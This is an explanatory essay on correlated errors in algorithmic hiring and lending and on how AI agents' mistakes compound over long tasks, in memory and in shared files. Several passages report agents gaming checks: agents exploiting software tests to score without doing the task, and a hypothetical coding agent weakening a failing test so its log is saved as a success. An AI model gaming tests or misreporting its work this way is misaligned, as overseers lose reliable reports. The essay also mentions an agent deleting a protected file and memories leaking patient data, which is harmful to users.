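An employer that wrongly rejects a job applicant rarely notices a loss. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, and the software recommended about 58% of applicants, or roughly 1,400 people. An employer could wrongly reject several hundred good applicants and still have plenty to choose from.

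Wrong rejections mostly hurt the applicants, who aren't pymetrics' customers and can't choose another vendor. A rival employer gains from hiring them only if it is short of good applicants. Competition should therefore correct wrong rejections best when workers or borrowers are scarce.

### If all the firms make the same mistake

Suppose ten firms each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, the chance is 10%.

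Most markets probably fall in between, and the outcome depends mainly on the mistakes that all the firms share. Suppose every firm's model rejects the same 5% of good applicants because it misreads something in their records, and each firm also rejects about 5% of the others at random. Each firm still rejects about 10% of good applicants, but the 5% whose records every model misreads never get an offer, however many firms they try.

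Researchers usually measure such *correlated errors*, mistakes that several systems make on the same cases, by comparing two systems at a time. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that these comparisons can't determine how often all the systems fail at once. A small example with three firms and four good applicants shows why.

| Good applicant | Firms that refuse them in market 1 | Firms that refuse them in market 2 |
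|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Dan | none | 1, 2 and 3 |

In both markets, each firm refuses two of the four people, and any two firms refuse one person in common. But everyone gets at least one offer in market 1, while Dan gets none in market 2.

Chen also tested 67 current language models on 330 maths problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

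### How often systems fail the same people

Commercial systems from different companies also tend to fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three such systems on each of 11 datasets. In one test of speech recognition, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

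The systems improved over the next two years, but mostly in cases that a competitor already handled correctly. Both competitors had also failed on 27% of the cases a system initially got wrong, but on only 10% of the cases it later corrected. Amazon's system for judging whether a text is positive or negative corrected 303 errors on one dataset, all on texts that at least one competitor had already classified correctly. This is a problem for the competition argument, according to which firms will seek out the customers nobody else serves.

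Language models show a similar pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice tests with three wrong answers per question. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

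Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked interviewees at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many were wrongly rejected.

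Forecasts of world events may be even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that level, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

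Shared training data is one possible cause of shared errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as their employment and health insurance. Models trained on the same records were more likely to all fail on the same person than models trained on separate samples of the same population. Average accuracy was almost identical in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In a test on photos of faces, models built on the same pretrained model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch.

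The models may also agree because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed Kim and colleagues' test data and allowed for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a flaw shared by all the models looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost unrelated, and the correlation emerged once they added other companies' models.

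When every firm refuses a good applicant, the result for the applicant is the same whether the firms' models share a flaw or the case is hard to judge, but the remedy differs. Training the models on different data might fix a shared flaw, but it can't help a borrower whose credit file is too thin for any model to judge.

In the pymetrics data, real job applicants were rejected for every position they applied for more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with about 3% expected from independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 42%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none, an outcome that would be extremely rare if the decisions were independent. This is partly because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect every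 application in that period.

Most of these people had a chance somewhere. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and 52 of them recommended even the least successful applicant. In a further simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%; ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. The average applicant actually submitted 1.24 applications through pymetrics.

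The researchers also found no excess of total rejections in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms. They suggest that the excess may be distinctive to relying on a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier experimenters deliberately made the fictional applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, so firms have more reason to reject the same ones. Neither dataset shows which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

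### Does a shared model harm the whole market?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the danger of many firms using the same model. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however many models the firms use, though sharing a model changes which ten. Someone who narrowly misses out at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next, even if both use the same model.

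This argument applies better to hiring than to lending. A bank can often lend to everyone above its cutoff, so refusing a good borrower doesn't free up a loan for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared model excludes more people when each firm takes everyone above a fixed score.

A shared model can also make the firms themselves worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two competing firms may both adopt a more accurate algorithm and end up with worse hires than before. Suppose two firms choose from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own judgement ranks her first 60% of the time, and a vendor's software does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, she is equally likely to be ranked second or third. The firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.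 The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the software | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm gains by using the software, whatever its rival does, so competition pushes both to use it. But when both do, each has a 42.5% chance instead of 44%, because the second firm to hire loses the benefit of an independent opinion.

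The loss in this example is small and disappears if the software is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Firms can also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms take their rivals' behaviour into account instead of all interviewing the same top scorers.

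### Why firms explore too little

A rival that wants to profit from another firm's wrong rejections first has to find them. In the lending example, a test of 400 loans earned about $8,000 if the refusal was a mistake and lost about $8,000 if it wasn't. A rival bank that sees a 30% chance of a mistake therefore expects to lose $3,200 on the test itself. If it could then make 5,000 profitable loans to the group, the chance of earning another $100,000 would easily justify the test. But if other banks see the repayments in credit records and immediately compete the profit away, the bank that ran the test is left with only the expected loss, so each bank has a reason to wait for another to run the test first.

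Competition doesn't always discourage firms from experimenting. Kuhnen and Oyer, in *Exploration for Human Capital*, found that firms were less willing to hire MBA graduates when they were unsure how well the candidates would fit their industry. This reluctance was stronger where replacing a bad hire cost more, and weaker where a firm had more direct competitors. Firms also valued trial periods, which make it cheaper to try out uncertain candidates.

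Most hiring algorithms rank applicants by their estimated chance of success and ignore how uncertain the estimate is, so they don't explore. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman built one that gives applicants extra credit for uncertainty. Suppose one applicant has an estimated 30% chance of success, give or take two points, and another with an unusual background has a 25% chance, give or take ten. A standard algorithm ranks the first applicant higher. An algorithm that uses the top of each range ranks the second higher (35% against 32%), and the firm learns more from hiring that person.

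*Hiring as Exploration* reports a test of the exploring algorithm on data from a large US company's recruitment for professional jobs. The algorithm chose interviewees who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the company had picked. A standard algorithm also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Both results measure quality by the company's own hiring decisions, so they can't show whether those decisions were right.

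Hedden and Raghavan, who otherwise defend shared models, agree that a market with many different models tends to explore more. A single model tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates everywhere.

### Employers who never revise a bad first impression

Employers without software can make the same mistake as the bank that stops lending after a few defaults. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models employers who learn how productive a group of workers is only by hiring from it. As with restaurants, overestimates disappear, but underestimates can persist because employers who underestimate a group may hire too few of its members to discover the error. An experimental labour market supported the model's main predictions.

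In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) found this pattern at one of the largest US retailers, using records on about a million workers and 27,000 managers. They counted a hire as a bad experience if the person left unusually soon. Managers had similar proportions of good and bad experiences with Black and white hires. Even so, managers' first experiences alone reduced their later hiring of Black workers by 7.3%, or about 1,000 people a year across the company. Bad experiences early in a manager's career had especially lasting effects.

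After a bad experience, a manager's later Black hires were less likely to turn out badly. Benson and Lepage think these managers had raised their standards for Black applicants. If so, they were probably rejecting people who would have done well, and the low failure rate among their hires would have made the stricter standard look justified.

Managers didn't seem to learn from the experiences of colleagues in the same store, although they could have found out about them easily. Benson and Lepage suggest that a hiring algorithm could help by combining many managers' experiences, which would average out much of the bad luck behind individual managers' mistakes. But if the algorithm wrongly rejected an applicant at one store, it would make the same error at every other store in the chain, where a different manager might have hired them.

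## Do an AI agent's mistakes compound during a long task?

An *AI agent* is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its own earlier results. A coding agent might read some files, change one, run the program and then decide what to do next. If it misreads a file early on, all its later changes may depend on that mistake. This is a feedback loop like the ones in lending and policing, but each round takes seconds instead of a year, and nobody retrains the model along the way.

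The best AI agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week, contrary to some researchers' forecast that small errors would make long tasks impossible for language models. Agents still make mistakes on individual steps, and some models make more of them after they have made a few, but agents can also find and undo mistakes. How well they do so depends largely on whether there is an easy and reliable way to check the work.

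### The arithmetic of many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, the longest task that an agent can complete with a success rate of *s* has

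$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Correcting mistakes has the same effect. If the agent corrects 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. To do as well over 10,000 steps, it would have to correct 99.9% of its mistakes.

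The 37% figure assumes that the agent repairs nothing, that the error rate is constant, that mistakes are independent and that every step matters. Sinha and colleagues note that they borrow similar assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written.)

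The last assumption is often false. If only ten of the 100 steps affect the result, the agent succeeds 90% of the time without correcting any mistakes.

The share of long tasks an agent completes also depends on whether its mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps in half of its tasks and never makes one in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks.

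Real failures do cluster like this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each task six times. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it reports how an agent using GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six identical results. Many of the failures therefore came from tasks the agent couldn't do at all, not from an unlucky slip along the way.

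### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

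All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model tested, with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. The error rate per step also rose as the task went on.

This could have happened because the record of the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a perfect record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is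 most likely to continue with another mistake.

Making models larger solved the problem of long records but not self-conditioning. Step-by-step reasoning solved self-conditioning in models trained to reason before they answer, but prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough. The trained models were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding older turns helped, but this only works if the agent doesn't need the earlier information.

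The reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. Without step-by-step reasoning, even very large models failed when they had to add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Both models date from 2025, and leading models now routinely reason before acting, so this simple form of self-conditioning is probably less of a problem for them.

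Self-conditioning is a reinforcing loop because mistakes in a model's record make further mistakes more likely. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps when its record is clean, and each percentage point of mistakes in the record adds half a point to its error rate. The gain is 0.5, so by the formula for a steady residue, the error rate settles at 1%/(1 − 0.5), or 2%. A model unaffected by its earlier mistakes has a gain of zero and stays at 1%.

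Self-conditioning doesn't change the 37% figure, however, because an agent has no mistakes to imitate until it has made one. It matters in tasks that don't fail immediately after a mistake, because it causes the agent to make more mistakes, which it then has to find and repair.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. In one of these failures, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates because it is often unclear which steps in such tasks were mistakes.

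### Where longer tasks break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer by adding subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, success rates typically held up or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply.

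With a constant error rate, the largest drop would come at the first added subtask, and later drops would be smaller. The sharp later drop instead suggests that errors become more likely as a task gets longer. But the added subtasks may also have been harder. The drop also came at very different points, after only a few added subtasks for agents on websites and later for those working with databases.

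Some of the failures were mistakes that spread. In one of the paper's examples, an agent builds a table that wrongly includes deleted records, then uses it for every later analysis. Others happened because the agent forgot an instruction. For example, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in its record. That agent fails because the task is long, and it made no earlier mistake that could have spread.

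Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also report that reliability falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. They tested ten models with publicly available weights on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to about 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and was 52% on longer tasks.

Their own figures mostly contradict the claim. Their prediction treats a long task as equivalent to four short ones, so a model that succeeds at 74% of short tasks should succeed at about 30% of long ones. One model with that short-task score succeeded at 63%, and eight of the ten models did better than predicted. The long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and if a long task counts as six short ones, all ten models did better than predicted.

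The type of work mattered more than its length. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Human working time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong, because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of similar length.

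### Do agents have a half-life?

METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half of the time. Length here is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model explained METR's results fairly well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in the task. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks, the same pattern as radioactive decay with a half-life of one hour.

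Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one more number, *k*, to the rule. If *T* is the agent's time horizon, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

A *k* of 1 gives the constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly about 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. The table shows the success rates these values imply.

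| Length of task | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the time horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the time horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the time horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do much better on very long tasks than the half-life rule predicts, and worse on short ones. If failures accumulated at a constant or rising rate, *k* would be 1 or more.

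The failure rate can fall even if agents never correct their mistakes. In the earlier example, where an agent makes mistakes in only half of its tasks, 43% of runs fail within the first 100 steps, but only 10% of the survivors fail in the next 100, because most of the surviving runs are on tasks where the agent never makes a mistake. METR's data compare different tasks instead of following an agent through a single one, so we can't use them to tell whether the rate falls for this reason or because agents correct themselves.

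The failure rate isn't constant over short tasks either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. If the rate were constant, the agent would have 15 times as much opportunity to fail on the longer tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

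### How long a task can agents complete now?

Agents have improved faster than predicted, even by forecasters who expected rapid progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. By March, METR estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

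In November, METR published results from a longer and more varied set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the feasible length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about eightfold since Cotra made her forecast. Under the half-life rule, agents would now make one eighth as many uncorrected errors per hour of human work, but this comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

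The speed of improvement is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours.

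A time horizon is also the task length at which the agent fails half the time, and many uses require far better reliability. For an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, the half-life rule predicts 99% success on tasks up to 35 minutes long. With a *k* of 0.6, the limit is two minutes. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a limit about 20 times longer, so he calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

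### Splitting a task and voting on each step

One way to stop errors from accumulating is to divide a task into tiny steps and have several copies of a model vote on each. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The 20-disc version takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

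The system accepted a move once it led every other move by a set number of votes. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. Without voting, the chance of completing the whole puzzle would be practically zero. If a move needs a lead of three votes, a wrong one wins about once in 970,000 steps, and the chance of completing the puzzle is about 34%. If it needs a lead of four, a wrong one wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance rises to 99%, with each step taking only about four votes on average.

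Voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If the model's most likely answer is wrong on one step in 10,000, voting will select about 100 wrong moves over the whole puzzle. The Towers of Hanoi also has a known strategy and divides neatly into separate moves, unlike most real projects.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly in their running-total task. Their voters worked from the full record of earlier turns, including any mistakes, whereas each voter in the puzzle worked from little more than the current position of the discs. Splitting a task therefore also protects against self-conditioning.

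### Tasks with a reliable check

Agents can get far in a long task when something outside the model rejects their mistakes. In computer-checked mathematics, a program called a *proof checker* accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. In 2026, a team of agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Another team, at Axiom Math, wrote one for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

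If each of those pages had a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake and nobody checked them, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about one in three million. This calculation doesn't apply when the checker is used, because the checker keeps wrong steps out of the proof. An agent that can prove an intermediate result in one out of five attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and the checker identifies the one that worked. The failed attempts only use computing time.

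Like a randomly approved loan, a proof checker provides an outside check, because its result doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. It can't check whether the formal statement of a theorem matches what mathematicians meant, so people still have to read that statement, which is very short for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Software tests are a weaker check, since a faulty program can pass them. Agents sometimes exploit this, and METR reviews its runs for cases where an agent scored well without properly doing the task. Tests still make repair much easier. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026), ten models extended a program step by step, and each had one chance to fix its code when a test failed. GPT-5 got furthest and repaired the largest share of its failures. But some smaller models repaired well and didn't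 get especially far, so avoiding mistakes and fixing them seem to be partly separate skills.

### Tasks without one

Without such a check, an agent has to rely on its own judgement or wait for a person's. If it makes mistakes on 1% of steps and its own review catches only half of them, it would complete 61% of 100-step tasks, compared with 90% if a test helps it catch nine mistakes out of ten. Its review may also miss the mistakes it is most likely to make, because the same model does both the work and the review.

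METR's November results include some tasks of this kind. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training is part of the reason, because developers can automatically reward a model for a correct program or calculation but not for a good choice of research direction, which may take months to evaluate. A reliable check therefore helps both when developers train the model and when the agent does the work.

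There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from internal company data that time horizons are far shorter in real research work than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with almost 27 hours on METR's scale. The 27-hour figure was extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR, so the true gap could be considerably smaller. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten the measured horizon even for an agent that made no mistakes.

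## What happens when agents build on their own and each other's work?

A mistake that an AI agent makes in one task can affect later tasks, including those of other agents. It can do so through four channels:

- Stored memory. Many agents keep notes between tasks. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient. Months later, it copies them into a reply to another.
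- Shared files and code. Suppose an agent splits an organisation's accounts into one file per type of expense and drops an entry. Any agent that later adds up the files will get the wrong total.
- Reports that people act on. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security firm, looks at flaws that Anthropic's AI models reported in other people's software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, but first they had to check them.
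- Logs used for later training. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a program, so it weakens the test that the program fails. If the developer saves the log as a success, the next model will learn to do the same.

In experiments, a single false memory usually fades, but agents that keep rewriting the same notes or files tend to damage them. The practical effect depends on how quickly someone finds and repairs the damage.

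### Errors in an agent's memory

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one false statement in the third turn of 15-turn conversations with two small language models that had long-term memory. In the next turn, this raised the share of answers that relied on the error by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. Eleven turns later, the increase was only 4 and 7 points, which implies that the effect shrank by about a fifth per turn (a gain of about 0.8). The error lasted longer in memory than in the conversation, so a direct question could still bring it out after the model had stopped mentioning it.

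In that test, the model rewrote its memory after every turn. When the researchers instead stored each exchange as a separate entry, the false entry mostly stayed.

But rewriting also removes correct information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After ten passes through the puzzles, it could solve only ten of the 19. When it instead wrote its notes in a single update covering all the puzzles, it still solved all 19, so the repeated rewriting caused the failures.

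Newer models showed a similar pattern when they could inspect, revise and delete their own notes while working through a series of puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with notes than without them. Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. Similarly, OpenAI notes that in long coding sessions, a model can leave out why a fix failed each time it summarises its work to save space. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, therefore now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes that it doesn't have to compress repeatedly.

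Keeping raw records of past tasks avoids the rewriting, but those records can also pass on errors. Suppose an agent writes down a false rule that it must restart a server before every test. Even if someone deletes the rule, the records still show many restarts followed by success, so the agent may infer it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). They found links between older and newer rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

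The proposed remedy is to keep the raw records, write fresh guidance for each task and then discard that guidance. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, agents using this method succeeded at 60% of new tasks. Agents with raw records alone succeeded at 54% and those with stored rules at 49%, both still better than the 41% for a standard agent without memory.

Agents can also check facts before storing them. In *ConsistencyGate* (2026), such a check reduced memory contamination from invented facts by 27% to 32% on two sets of real conversations, so most of the contamination remained.

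Accurate memories can also cause harm, as in the medical practice. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents the same test requests at intervals as the agents' memories filled up with ordinary work. They counted a violation, such as leaking private information, only if the same model behaved safely without memory. Violations rose to between 30% and 50% of requests with memory designs that searched the whole history, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with designs that favoured recent entries. The researchers had chosen requests that caused problems in a pilot, so violations would be much rarer in everyday use. A monitor that examined the retrieved memories before the agent answered caught at least 97% of violations, but its reported scores imply that about half of its alarms were false.

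### Files and code that agents edit repeatedly

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, ten times over, so a perfect model would have ended with the original document. After these 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

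The damage from these errors slowed over time, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 96.8% of the content in the first pair of edits. If every later pair had done the same proportional damage, 72% would have remained at the end, instead of the actual 81%. The slowdown may be partly because the test repeated some edits, which could have affected passages that were already damaged.

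Python code was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved nearly all of it. Nobody checked the documents between edits, and all the models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer agents working with human reviewers would probably do less damage.

Code can still get worse in ways that are hard to see. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), language models revised the same programs ten times. Security flaws accumulated, and later revisions added them at a higher rate than early ones. When researchers asked for better security, the models often fixed obvious flaws while adding new ones, and the code looked more sophisticated each time.

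These side effects arise because a model improving one thing, such as speed, may remove something else, such as a check on user input. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found that security still deteriorated in 28.6% of cases when the instructions explicitly asked the model to strengthen it. That experiment used GPT-4o, a much older model, so the rate may not apply to current agents.

### False improvements from a reused benchmark

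Some agents improve a program by proposing changes and keeping those that score better on a benchmark. Suppose an agent proposes eight changes, none of which makes a real difference. If each has an even chance of scoring slightly higher than the current version, at least one will score higher 99.6% of the time, and the agent will accept it as an improvement. If the agent keeps using the same benchmark, later changes also become tailored to that benchmark's questions.

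In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classifies types of forest, using the same 2,000 test cases throughout. The researchers checked each accepted change on 50,000 other cases. Over 30 runs with the worst of the selection rules they tried, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

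The false improvements did little lasting harm. The simplest rule, which accepted the best-scoring change in each round, let through 75 false improvements over 30 runs. The researchers' own method let through none, yet both improved the program's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

The language model receives only the decision to accept or reject each change, and the method requires stronger evidence in later rounds. With an overall error limit of 5%, the method's formula implies that the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is only a little over twice as large in round 100, after three accepted changes, as in round one. But the experiment covered just one simple task, and false improvements could matter more in tasks where a bad change is harder to outweigh.

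A benchmark can also reward changes that make an agent worse. Suppose an agent can solve 20 problems, but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so it scores zero. Each update then makes it fast enough on one more problem but unable to solve another. After ten updates, its score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of problems it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that this can happen, though not that it is common, and recommends occasional tests with a longer time limit.

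### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same total computing budget. They report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. But those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, and the differences in how many tasks failed were much smaller.

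| Organisation | Reported error amplification | Tasks completed | Failed tasks, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and workers | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator, with some debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

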